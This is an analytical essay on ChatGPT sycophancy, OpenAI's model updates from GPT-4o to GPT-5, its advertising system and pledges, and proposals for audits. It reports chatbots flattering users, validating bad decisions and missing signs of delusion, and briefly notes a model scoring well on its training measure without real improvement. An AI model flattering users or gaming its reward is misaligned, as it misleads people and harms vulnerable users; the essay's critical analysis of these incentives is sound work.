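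HH is a poor example of tolerating drift, because OpenAI withdrew it after only about three days, despite evidence that it brought people back more often. However, that evidence came from a short test with a small number of users, and public ridicule had also given the company reason to think the update might hurt it.

The restored version, known internally as GG, is a better example. It was released in March and was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman wrote had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was better at mathematics, science and coding than the version before it, and that OpenAI did not want to lose those gains.

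GPT-4o remained the default for another fourteen weeks. During that time, OpenAI adjusted the standing instructions of the version still in use. According to Schechner and colleagues, it also declared a "code orange" over sycophancy and devoted more resources to the problem. Quartz explains that OpenAI rates the urgency of problems as yellow, orange or red. OpenAI therefore knew of the milder drift and left much of it in place while it worked on a replacement. Whether that counts as tolerating the drift depends on how quickly the company could have trained a less agreeable model that kept the gains in mathematics and coding, which outsiders do not know.

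### GPT-5, and the return of GPT-4o

OpenAI released the replacement, GPT-5, on 7 August. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the model, states that OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy during training and used the score as one of the reward signals, so flattery now counted against an answer. On a fixed set of test messages, the main version of GPT-5 scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early A/B tests on real conversations, sycophantic answers became 69 percent less common among free users and 75 percent less common among paying ones.

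OpenAI measured these results itself, and a model can learn to score well on the measure used in its training without improving as much elsewhere. But outside evidence also suggests improvement. Overt praise in ChatGPT fell by about half between the two models Kirgis and colleagues studied, and researchers at Stanford and MIT told The New York Times that GPT-5 handled mental health crises better.

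The figures for free and paying users also provide a baseline. OpenAI can evidently measure sycophancy separately for each group, and by August 2025, when neither group saw advertisements, it had reduced sycophancy by similar amounts in both.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the app without notice when it released GPT-5. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) quotes a user who relied on it for creative work and "emotional nuance". Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes another, who said in a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes that GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression. Such users were the most likely to post about the removal, but OpenAI took them seriously. On 8 August Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers and to watch how much they used it. By 12 August it was available again to all paying users.

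Ticong (2025), in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, connects the decision to reinstate GPT-4o to customers leaving. Losing 100,000 subscribers at $20 a month would cost OpenAI $24 million a year in revenue. OpenAI (2026) says it brought GPT-4o back because some Plus and Pro users wanted more time to move their creative work to the new model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. The two explanations can both be true, since a company has a financial reason to listen to dissatisfied subscribers.

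OpenAI brought back GPT-4o, the more agreeable model, only for paying users, which is the opposite of what a simple theory about advertising would predict. But it fits the earlier arithmetic for a free plan without advertisements, where extra messages cost the provider money until the user subscribes. OpenAI may also have wanted to avoid the expense of running an old model for hundreds of millions of people.

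Offering an old model as an option is different from leaving a flattering one as everybody's default. Subscribers who chose GPT-4o knew it was different and wanted it, but they may not have known how much the difference affected the advice they got. Days before launching GPT-5, OpenAI had acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

OpenAI also made GPT-5 itself more pleasant. On 15 August it announced small touches such as "Good question" and "Great start", according to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*. OpenAI said that these were not flattery and that its tests showed no rise in sycophancy. That may well be true of this change, but several small changes like it could together make the model more sycophantic.

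OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice, explaining that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day. If that means 0.1 percent of all users, and about one in twelve paid, GPT-4o's users were roughly 1.2 percent of paying customers. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes how strongly some of them felt. By the time it retired the model, OpenAI had used their feedback to shape the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, so these newer models kept part of what people liked about GPT-4o.

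ChatAI's *OpenAI Pulls GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and More in Major ChatGPT Model Shift* (2026) points out that OpenAI retired GPT-4o within days of the first advertisements. Removing the model cost OpenAI no advertising income, because the plans on which VentureBeat reported its return, from Plus to Enterprise, were not among those that later carried advertisements. The retirement therefore should not count as a correction made by an ad-funded chatbot.

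### The October "Code Orange"

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 again to improve its handling of distressed users. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts and achieved a 65 to 80 percent reduction in answers that fell short of its standards.

OpenAI also estimated how many people might need this protection. In a sample of conversations, 0.07 percent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 percent showed signs of strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 560,000 and 1.2 million people. If everyone in both groups left, ChatGPT would lose less than a quarter of a percent of its weekly users. A correction that affected only these groups would therefore have reduced use very little. The larger risk was that a less validating tone would put off everybody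 else.

In the same month, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees, according to four employees who saw it and described it to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and warned that the safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. A linked memo set several goals, including increasing daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

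The difficulty of that target depends on how OpenAI meant to reach it. If existing users were to open ChatGPT more often, someone who used it on 20 days a month would have to use it on 21. Keeping more users would work more slowly. Suppose a chatbot has 100 users, loses 10 percent each month and gains 10 new ones. If it starts losing only 9 percent, it will have fewer than 103 users after three months. A product manager with a December deadline would therefore look for a way to bring existing users back more often, as HH had done in the A/B test.

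The target did not require flattery, since a faster or more reliable chatbot could also bring people back. Google was gaining users at the time with a popular image generator. Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, told The New York Times that the company pays attention to whether people return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. People often do return for that reason, but the company had already learned from April's update that flattery can also raise the return rate.

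Altman announced in mid-October that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and that ChatGPT could become more like a friend again. Users could choose a personality such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly". This gives some control to people who want frank advice. But the candle seller might choose "friendly" because she likes a pleasant tone, without meaning to ask for a more favourable opinion of her business.

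### The December "code red"

On 1 December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" because he wanted staff to concentrate on ChatGPT. Google's Gemini 3 model had overtaken OpenAI's on LM Arena the month before. Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a 'code red'* lists better personalisation, speed and reliability among his aims, along with the ability to answer more kinds of questions.

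The memo did include a call for more use of user feedback. According to Schechner and colleagues, its first priority was to improve the model through "better use of user signals", and one example of where OpenAI should be was the top of LM Arena. They interpret this as increasing the kind of training that had made GPT-4o so agreeable. Tangermann, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*, goes further and describes OpenAI as pursuing engagement even if that makes its models more sycophantic.

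The words quoted from the memo do not support a claim that strong. "Better use" could include giving less weight to a thumbs-up that only rewards praise, and Altman reportedly believed that OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of the method. A spokeswoman said that the company balances users' feedback with expert review. LM Arena is still a worrying example to choose, because its visitors vote for the answer they prefer, usually long before they could learn how the advice turned out.

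OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.2, that month, after executives overruled employees who wanted more time to improve it. It is hard to tell whether the memo made later models more agreeable, because Conlon and Schwardmann tested 54 models through developer access rather than the app.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that Altman also told staff in the memo to delay work on advertising and on AI agents, which carry out tasks for users. OpenAI announced its advertising plans less than seven weeks later.

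OpenAI may have chosen the delay in December because it cared more about having a good product than about advertising income. Or the delay may have been good advertising strategy, because advertisers pay for an audience and OpenAI was in danger of losing part of its audience to Google. Either motive would have led to the same decision, so the delay is little evidence for one over the other.

### How much advertising could explain

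OpenAI's decisions in 2025 show that a chatbot company can face these incentives without advertising. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI expected nearly $10 billion in revenue from ChatGPT that year, all of it before ChatGPT carried any advertisements. The company still measured its updates by how many people returned, released HH partly on that basis, and gave a more agreeable model back to customers who were threatening to leave.

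The same record shows that a company can correct drift even when users like the drifted version. GPT-5 is the strongest example, because OpenAI trained it with a penalty for sycophancy and was not responding to an immediate scandal when it released the model. OpenAI may also have had financial reasons for the correction. By late November 2025, it faced five wrongful-death lawsuits, and some families accused it of putting engagement ahead of safety. Its first explanation of the April update also described sycophancy as unsettling to users, who might eventually leave. OpenAI may therefore have expected candour to be profitable in the long run, even if people used ChatGPT less in the short run.

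Plans for advertising complicate the case, because a company that expects to sell advertisements next year has a reason to keep free users this year, even if they cost it money now. In the invented comparison, drift lost the provider about $1 on each free user without advertisements and earned it $12 with them. If the provider did not yet know whether it would introduce advertisements, a chance of a little under one in ten that it would do so would be enough to make drift look profitable. This assumes advertisements that start immediately and earn 3 cents a message, which is far more than ChatGPT's have earned so far, so the real threshold was probably much higher.

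This explanation is weakest for April, because there is no public evidence that advertising played a part in the decision. It is stronger for October, because a target for daily active users counts free users as much as paying ones, and OpenAI's staff were working on advertising by early December at the latest. But free users were also valuable because some would subscribe later, and because a growing audience helped OpenAI raise money from investors, who had valued it at $500 billion. OpenAI had also promised to spend up to $1.4 trillion on data centres and chips, which slower growth would have made harder to pay for.

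These causes all became stronger in the same few months, so the order of events does not show which of them influenced OpenAI's decisions. Internal documents might, if they showed whether the people who approved updates saw forecasts of advertising income. Hill and Valentino-DeVries's sources describe return rates and competition, and Schechner and colleagues' sources describe a struggle between those who wanted a popular product and those who wanted better research. Neither group describes anybody rejecting a correction because it would reduce advertising income. That is weak evidence against the advertising explanation, since most of the reported disputes took place before OpenAI had any advertising income.

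Comparing OpenAI's decisions before and after it introduced advertisements would help a little more. In August 2025, GPT-5 reduced sycophancy for both free and paying users. A year later, OpenAI gave the more candid version of GPT-5.6 Sol to Plus and Pro subscribers, and the smaller Luna to the plans with advertisements. This difference is consistent with advertising having made correction less attractive, but also with OpenAI simply reserving its more expensive model for paying customers. Measuring sycophancy rates for Luna and Sol in the app, in the same way as the 69 and 75 percent reductions, would at least show whether users who see advertisements now get more flattering answers.

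## How ChatGPT's advertising is sold, and what companies have promised

Correcting engagement drift reduces OpenAI's advertising income only if the messages lost as a result would have carried advertisements that earned money. How often messages earn advertising income depends on how ChatGPT chooses advertisements and what OpenAI charges advertisers for. Two OpenAI engineering leads, Ritendra Datta and Karthik Gopalratnam, described the system in *Rethinking the ad stack around a new user journey*, posted on OpenAI's *Engineering* page on 21 October 2026.

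### From a conversation to an advertisement

One model writes ChatGPT's answer. A separate one, which OpenAI calls the orchestrator, looks for an advertisement to put underneath. Three press reports, AdExchanger's *How OpenAI Decides Which ChatGPT Ads To Show You*, Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), between them describe these steps:

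1. The orchestrator reads the conversation and condenses it into a summary. If ad personalisation is on, it also considers what OpenAI regards as nonsensitive information from the user's earlier chats.
2. It writes one or more search queries for things the user might want to buy.
3. The ad system looks for advertisements that match. It compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so a chat about candle jars lies close to an advertisement for glassware.
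4. The system filters out unsuitable candidates and scores the rest.
5. The best candidates enter an auction, which picks a winner and sets the price.
6. ChatGPT shows the winner below the answer, or shows nothing.

The queries can combine topics the user never connected. In OpenAI's example, someone asks about a two-day trip to Yosemite and later about a shoe brand's new products, and the system searches for shoes suited to a hiking trip. OpenAI calls showing no advertisement "an ordinary, successful outcome" when nothing fits.

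OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a guide for advertisers, describes the auction as "relevance-weighted" and "second-price". Such an auction usually multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. Suppose a jar supplier bids $3 a click with a relevance score of 0.9, and a website builder bids $4 with a score of 0.5. The jar supplier wins by 2.7 to 2.0 and pays $2.22, because 2.22 × 0.9 is about 2.0. Its own bid doesn't set the price it pays, so it has little reason to bid less than a click is worth to it. Asad Awan, who leads product and engineering for OpenAI's advertising, told AdExchanger that the company wants advertisers to bid honestly.

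OpenAI also says the orchestrator assesses an advertisement's value to the user before its value to the advertiser. But the two overlap, because OpenAI judges what a user wants partly with models that predict clicks and purchases.

All of this is OpenAI's own account, and Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, cautions that it is not independent evidence. Limited outside evidence supports part of it. For *How ChatGPT serves ads. Here's the full attribution loop*, a researcher captured the traffic between ChatGPT and consenting users' phones. Ads arrived as separate units in the same stream as the answer. One account received six different ads in six conversations, mostly matched to the topic. A chat about tours in Beijing brought up an ad for a trip to the Great Wall, while a chat about planning a visit to Beijing brought up one for Chinese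 food delivery.

The captured traffic shows how an advertisement reaches the screen. But drift comes from training, and the traffic can't show which signals OpenAI used to train the model that wrote the answer.

### What advertisers pay for

When the test began in February, OpenAI charged by the view. Digiday's *ChatGPT enters the ad game. Now what?* put the starting price at about $60 per thousand views, or 6 cents each, about as much as premium television. OpenAI added the option to pay by the click in May, according to its *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026). OpenAI says that by the end of August most campaigns were bidding for clicks or for outcomes such as sales, though these campaigns may not account for most of the money spent.

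| What the advertiser chooses | What it pays for | When a longer chat earns OpenAI more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Views | Each thousand views | Whenever the extra messages carry advertisements |
| Clicks | Each valid click | When the extra advertisements draw extra clicks |
| Conversions, such as sales | Often still each valid click, but the system looks for likely buyers | When the extra advertisements draw clicks from likely buyers |

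OpenAI can still gain from longer conversations as it shifts toward charging by the click. Suppose the candle seller sees five advertisements in an evening. At 6 cents a view, OpenAI earns 30 cents. At $3 a click, it also earns 30 cents on average if she clicks on 2 in every 100 advertisements she sees. If drift prolongs her conversation and she sees seven advertisements, both figures rise to 42 cents. Charging by the click weakens the link between conversation length and revenue only if people ignore the extra advertisements or their clicks turn out to be worthless.

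There are some signs that clicks on ChatGPT's advertisements can be worthless. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) reported in August that ChatGPT placed advertisements and drew clicks at a reasonable rate, but that problems arose after the click. A shop that pays for such clicks will eventually lower its bid. Bidding for conversions should speed this up, because the system would then direct advertisements away from people who click out of idle curiosity. Extra conversation unrelated to buying would lose much of its value to advertisers, though perhaps only after some months of disappointing results.

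OpenAI also has more ad space than it can sell. The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*, which cites three people familiar with the deals, describes arrangements with two companies whose software lets advertisers buy space across many websites. While space goes unsold, longer chats mostly add to the unsold space. Some of that space may be empty because no suitable ad was available, and longer chats would not help much there either. But if the deals bring in enough advertisers to fill the space, extra messages will start to earn money. The shortage of advertisers is therefore a temporary restraint on the incentive to prolong chats, and OpenAI is trying to end it.

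The link was even weaker in the first weeks. AdExchanger's *I Asked ChatGPT Where My Ads Were* reported that the February test included only some eligible users, with the rest to follow within several weeks and logged-out users in a later round.

A newer format could tie income to conversation more directly. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents in September. A user who clicks on an advertisement can chat with an agent that a business sponsors. The business chooses the material the agent draws on, such as a product list or help pages. In AdExchanger's *OpenAI Says Sponsored Chats Are The Future*, Colleen Coulter, OpenAI's global lead for ad solutions, says these agents are the future of advertising in AI products.

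A wax supplier would have an obvious reason to want its agent to encourage the candle seller. The agent could call her shop a lovely idea, recommend a starter kit and never ask about her rent, while ChatGPT's own answers stayed as cautious as they were in spring. OpenAI's promise about answers covers what ChatGPT says, but it's unclear whether it covers a sponsor's agent. This is a guess about where the format could lead, since the agents are new and so far may well be used mainly to answer questions about delivery times.

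### Conversations that carry no advertisements

OpenAI does not show advertisements to accounts it identifies as belonging to people under 18, or near conversations about health, mental health or politics. Datta told AdExchanger that ChatGPT receives "millions of requests per minute", so OpenAI turns its written policies into models that sort conversations automatically. Someone discussing her own mental illness should see no advertisements, though someone learning about mental illness in general might.

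These exclusions count in OpenAI's favour. An agreeable chatbot probably does the most harm to people who are delusional, suicidal or very lonely. If OpenAI's filters work, it earns no advertising money from conversations with them but still pays for the computing. Considering only the revenue from those conversations, advertising gives the company no reason to prolong them.

But most bad advice falls outside the exclusions. The candle seller is talking about a business, so advertisers could use her autumn conversation to sell her packaging, a web address or an accounting program. In a similar example from AdExchanger, someone who asks how to format a résumé may see an advertisement for a design service. AdExchanger also cites OpenAI research from mid-2025, which found that 8.5 percent of queries were about making decisions and solving problems. Some of those are about health or politics,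 but a bad decision about a house or a job can also be ruinous.

The exclusions may also shrink. When the test began, OpenAI described them as conditions of the test and said it would "expand responsibly" as its safeguards matured. In February, OpenAI listed mental health, without qualification, among the topics near which advertisements could not appear. By autumn, it was distinguishing between personal and general conversations about mental health. OpenAI may have loosened the rule or only explained more fully how it had always worked.

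The stronger counter-argument is that a user can bring in ad revenue even if most of her conversations don't. Someone who confides in ChatGPT every night is likely to ask it about running shoes in the morning, when she might otherwise have used Google. Awan said that if shoes a user had shown interest in went on sale, ChatGPT might show her the offer several days later, in a chat about revising a work email. By the end of August, advertisers could also upload lists of email addresses and phone numbers to reach particular customers.

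The earlier arithmetic left open whether chatbot advertisers would target the topic or the person. ChatGPT now targets ads partly by topic and partly by person, so conversations with no commercial content can sometimes earn money.

How much engagement drift advertising could pay for depends on which users are affected. Suppose a message costs 1 cent to answer, as assumed earlier, and each advertisement brings in the launch price of 6 cents a view. A lonely user who sends 30 emotional messages a day, none of them with advertisements, costs OpenAI $2.10 a week. She would have to see 35 extra advertisements elsewhere in ChatGPT each week to cover that, which seems unlikely. If drift leads an ordinary user to send 20 more messages a month, the extra cost is 20 cents, which four extra advertisements a month would cover, or ten if a view brings in only 2 cents.

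On these figures, OpenAI would lose money on intense attachment but could easily gain from a slight change in everybody. The earlier example of two heavy users pointed to almost the reverse, because their extra messages were assumed to carry as many advertisements as anyone else's. This is good news for the people at greatest risk, but slight drift is also the hardest to notice.

Europe may offer a way to check some of this. Search Engine Journal reports that, according to OpenAI's user help pages, people in the European Economic Area and Switzerland will not see personalised advertisements at first. Extra conversation unrelated to shopping should therefore earn OpenAI less there than in the United States. OpenAI could compare the two, but outsiders would need its data to do so.

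### What OpenAI's promises rule out

In January, before showing any advertisements, OpenAI published five principles for advertising. Two of them contain three commitments that might limit engagement drift. The other three, which cover OpenAI's mission, users' privacy and users' control over their data, have little to do with drift.

| Commitment | What would break it | What it allows |
| --- | --- | --- |
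| Advertisements do not influence answers | Recommending a product because its maker paid | Training the answering model on users' approval or return visits |
| No optimising for time spent | Choosing an update because it lengthens sessions | Choosing an update because more people come back each day |
| Trust and user experience come before revenue | Keeping a profitable feature that OpenAI knows people distrust | Keeping a flattering model that people trust more |

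The promise that ads won't influence answers, usually called answer independence, is the easiest to believe. OpenAI runs its ad system separately from the one that writes replies, and EconoTimes notes that a slow or broken ad service doesn't delay an answer. If the separation works as described, a sponsor cannot buy a recommendation as Wu and colleagues' imaginary airlines did.

But advertising can affect the model even if no advertisement affects an answer. Suppose OpenAI has two candidate updates, and one brings free users back slightly more often. Before February 2026, an extra visit from someone who never subscribed only cost the company money, but now it may also bring in revenue. A manager who knows this can choose the update that brings users back more often, without any involvement from the orchestrator, the auction or the advertisers.

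OpenAI trained the April 2025 update, the company's worst known case of drift, partly on thumbs-up clicks and released it after people in the trial came back more often. If ChatGPT had carried advertisements that month, the release would not have broken the promise of answer independence or, as far as the public record shows, the promise about time spent.

Commentators have mostly doubted the promise about time spent. It is harder to believe than the promises about answers and privacy, according to a column that Advisor Perspectives (2026) republished in January. Reece (2026) wrote that a company making money from advertisements will find it hard not to optimise for more of them, and hoped advertising would remain a small part of OpenAI's business.

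A company could keep the promise and still pursue return visits, because daily active users and time spent are different measures. Someone who opens ChatGPT on 20 days a month for 12 minutes each day spends 240 minutes with it. If an update leads her to open it on 21 days for 11 minutes each, she spends 231. She uses it on 5 percent more days, the increase in daily use that OpenAI was targeting at the end of 2025, but spends almost 4 percent less time on it. An agreeable chatbot might produce this pattern if people feel reassured sooner but want reassurance more often.

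OpenAI has since described the commitment in narrower terms. Awan told AdExchanger that the company isn't using advertisements to keep people on ChatGPT longer. The main concern, however, is that ChatGPT's answers will keep people around to see the advertisements. Hardly anyone fears that the advertisements themselves will do this, since they rarely make people stay. When OpenAI went over its principles again in February, its passage on long-term value covered helping people discover products but not time spent. That omission is weak evidence of a change, since the same post refers back to the January principles and OpenAI has never publicly withdrawn the pledge.

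The commitment to trust depends on how OpenAI measures trust. In March OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and said that few people dismissed the advertisements. In August it said that its measures of trust, relevance and overall experience had stayed strong. It gave no figures either time. Both statements concern how people react to advertisements, so readers would learn little about drift even if OpenAI published every number. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people trusted a chatbot more after it had taken their side. A provider could therefore put measured trust ahead of revenue and still keep a flattering model.

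The promises still do some good. A specific public promise is more embarrassing for a company to break, and staff can quote it when they object to a decision. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, can also act against companies that deceive their customers. In such a case, an internal target for minutes per user would be awkward evidence against OpenAI, though a target for daily users would not.

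### Hitzig's resignation

Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had worked as a researcher at OpenAI for two years, resigned in February 2026 as the company began testing advertisements. In a New York Times essay, *OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit.*, she objected to advertising built on what people had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and beliefs when they thought it had no ulterior motive. AdExchanger quotes her warning that this could allow manipulation "in ways we don't have the tools to understand, let alone prevent". She did not claim that advertising is wrong in itself, and she accepted that running a chatbot is expensive.

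She expected OpenAI's first advertisements to follow its principles but doubted that later ones would, because the company was building a business that would give it an incentive to override its own rules. Facebook had once promised people control over their data and a vote on its policies, but those commitments eroded. She also pointed to reports that OpenAI was already trying to increase daily active users, which probably made its model more flattering.

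Events since then partly support her prediction. In February, OpenAI said that if several advertisers were competing for a place, it would show the most relevant one first. It now considers bids too. OpenAI has also added customer lists and Sponsored Agents, and AdExchanger reports that the company aims for $100 billion in advertising revenue by 2030, a hundred times August's rate. Coulter declined to confirm that figure. Some change is normal for an advertising business over ten months, and none of these changes breaks a published principle. They show the growth Hitzig predicted, but not yet the broken promises she expected to follow.

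One of Hitzig's three proposed alternatives is for customers who get a great deal of value from AI, mainly businesses, to subsidise free access for everyone else. In August, advertising made up about $1 billion of OpenAI's $40 billion run rate, so the company could have replaced it by earning only about 2.6 percent more from its other sources of revenue. Replacing $100 billion in advertising revenue would be much harder. Even with a subsidy, OpenAI would still have other reasons to want free users to return, such as the hope that they will subscribe.

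Another of her proposals would keep the advertisements but put the use of personal data under binding, independent oversight. Alternatively, a trust or cooperative with a legal duty to act in users' interests could control the data. Whether either would help with drift depends on what counts as personal data. OpenAI could go on training its models on thumbs-up clicks if the overseers could decide only which chats advertisers may benefit from. The power to keep those clicks out of training as well would give the overseers more control over drift than OpenAI's own principles give anyone.

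OpenAI's executives have mostly defended advertising as a way to widen access. At Davos in January, Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, said the company's mission was not "for the benefit of humanity who can pay", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026). Benji Shomair, who runs monetisation, told the conference that AdExchanger covered in November that OpenAI puts user trust first, user value next and advertisers last. He also said it has turned down some requests from its advertising partners, but didn't say which.

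People who can't afford $20 a month are probably better off with a chatbot that carries advertisements than with none, unless its advice is bad enough to hurt them. Hitzig agreed that people without money should have access. She worried about how the company would change its product once advertisers were paying for it, which the argument about access doesn't address.

### Anthropic's case against advertisements

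In a February 2026 post called *Claude is a space to think*, Anthropic argued that many conversations with Claude are personal and that an advertisement beside them would be out of place. It gave the example of a user who mentions sleeping badly. An assistant without advertisers can look into possible causes, such as stress or habits, while one with advertisers also has a reason to look for a chance to sell something.

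Beyond its complaint about biased recommendations, the post said that even advertisements kept separate from the answers would give a company a reason to get people to spend more time and return more often, when the most useful conversation may be a short one. OpenAI's pledge about time spent does not cover return visits.

Anthropic made a cruder point in its Super Bowl commercials. In one, a man asks a trainer how to get fit and hears about insoles that would make him taller. OpenAI has separated its advertisements from its answers to prevent this, so the commercials were unfair to ChatGPT as it worked then. According to AIChief, Altman called Anthropic "dishonest" and said it sold an expensive product to "rich people". He added that more people used ChatGPT for free in Texas than used Claude in the whole United States.

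Refusing advertisements has been good business. AdExchanger cites estimates that daily downloads of Claude rose from about 63,000 in January to a peak of about 225,000 in mid-February, and that its daily users rose by 11 percent after the game. The commercials were expensive and widely discussed, so publicity alone may explain some of this growth. Digiday's *‘Being very careful’* notes that the commercials began on the day OpenAI told its first advertisers that the launch would move from 6 to 9 February. Some marketers suspected that OpenAI was waiting for the attention to fade.

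A commercial motive doesn't make Anthropic's argument wrong. It may make the promise to carry no advertisements more reliable for a while, because customers who came for an ad-free chatbot could leave if Anthropic added advertisements. But Anthropic has left itself room to change its mind, and has said only that it would explain its reasons.

Anthropic's case is weaker because it leaves out the company's own commercial incentives. Most of its revenue rises with use, and its subscriptions last longer when people enjoy the product, so it also has a reason to count return visits. By its own argument, Anthropic should want outsiders to check whether Claude is drifting, and the absence of advertisements does not replace that check. In Klem and Peters' comparison, Claude's app was less sycophantic than ChatGPT's but more sycophantic than Gemini's.

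### Who could check

Advertisers are poorly placed to hold OpenAI to its promises. They receive totals for views, clicks and sales, but Search Engine Journal reports that Vijaye Raji, OpenAI's chief technology officer for applications, has said they should not expect reports on the prompts that triggered their advertisements. This protects users' privacy, but it also means that advertisers can't tell whether their advertisements appeared beside sound advice or flattery. The first advertisers also could not speak freely, because OpenAI's guidelines, which Digiday has seen, asked them to submit public statements about the company for review.

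*OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, proposes that regulators require regular independent audits of AI advertising, ban paid influence over answers, and require companies to keep the teams that optimise advertising separate from those that shape a model's behaviour. Separating the teams would stop an advertising manager from asking for a more talkative model, but it would not help if both teams worked toward the same company-wide target for daily users, because the model team would then have its own reason to make the model more talkative.

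An audit of the ad system alone would have a similar gap, because it could confirm that the orchestrator never changes an answer and still miss a training signal that rewards praise. To find drift, auditors would need to see which signals OpenAI trains the answering model on, how much each one counts, and which results led managers to release an update. They would also need to run their own sycophancy test in the app, on accounts with and without ads.

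In January 2026, Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to OpenAI and six other companies, including Google, Meta and Anthropic, seeking answers about advertising in chatbots. He was concerned that it could exploit people's trust in a chatbot, and that companies might use sensitive conversations to target advertisements later. OpenAI has said that the orchestrator uses only nonsensitive information from past chats, which addresses part of his concern if the filters work. Markey's letter can't force the companies to hand over their training signals.

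Markey's proposed Youth AI Privacy Act is about young people. ChatGPT already shows no advertisements to accounts it identifies as belonging to minors, so a law limited to minors would do little about the incentive created by showing advertisements to adults.
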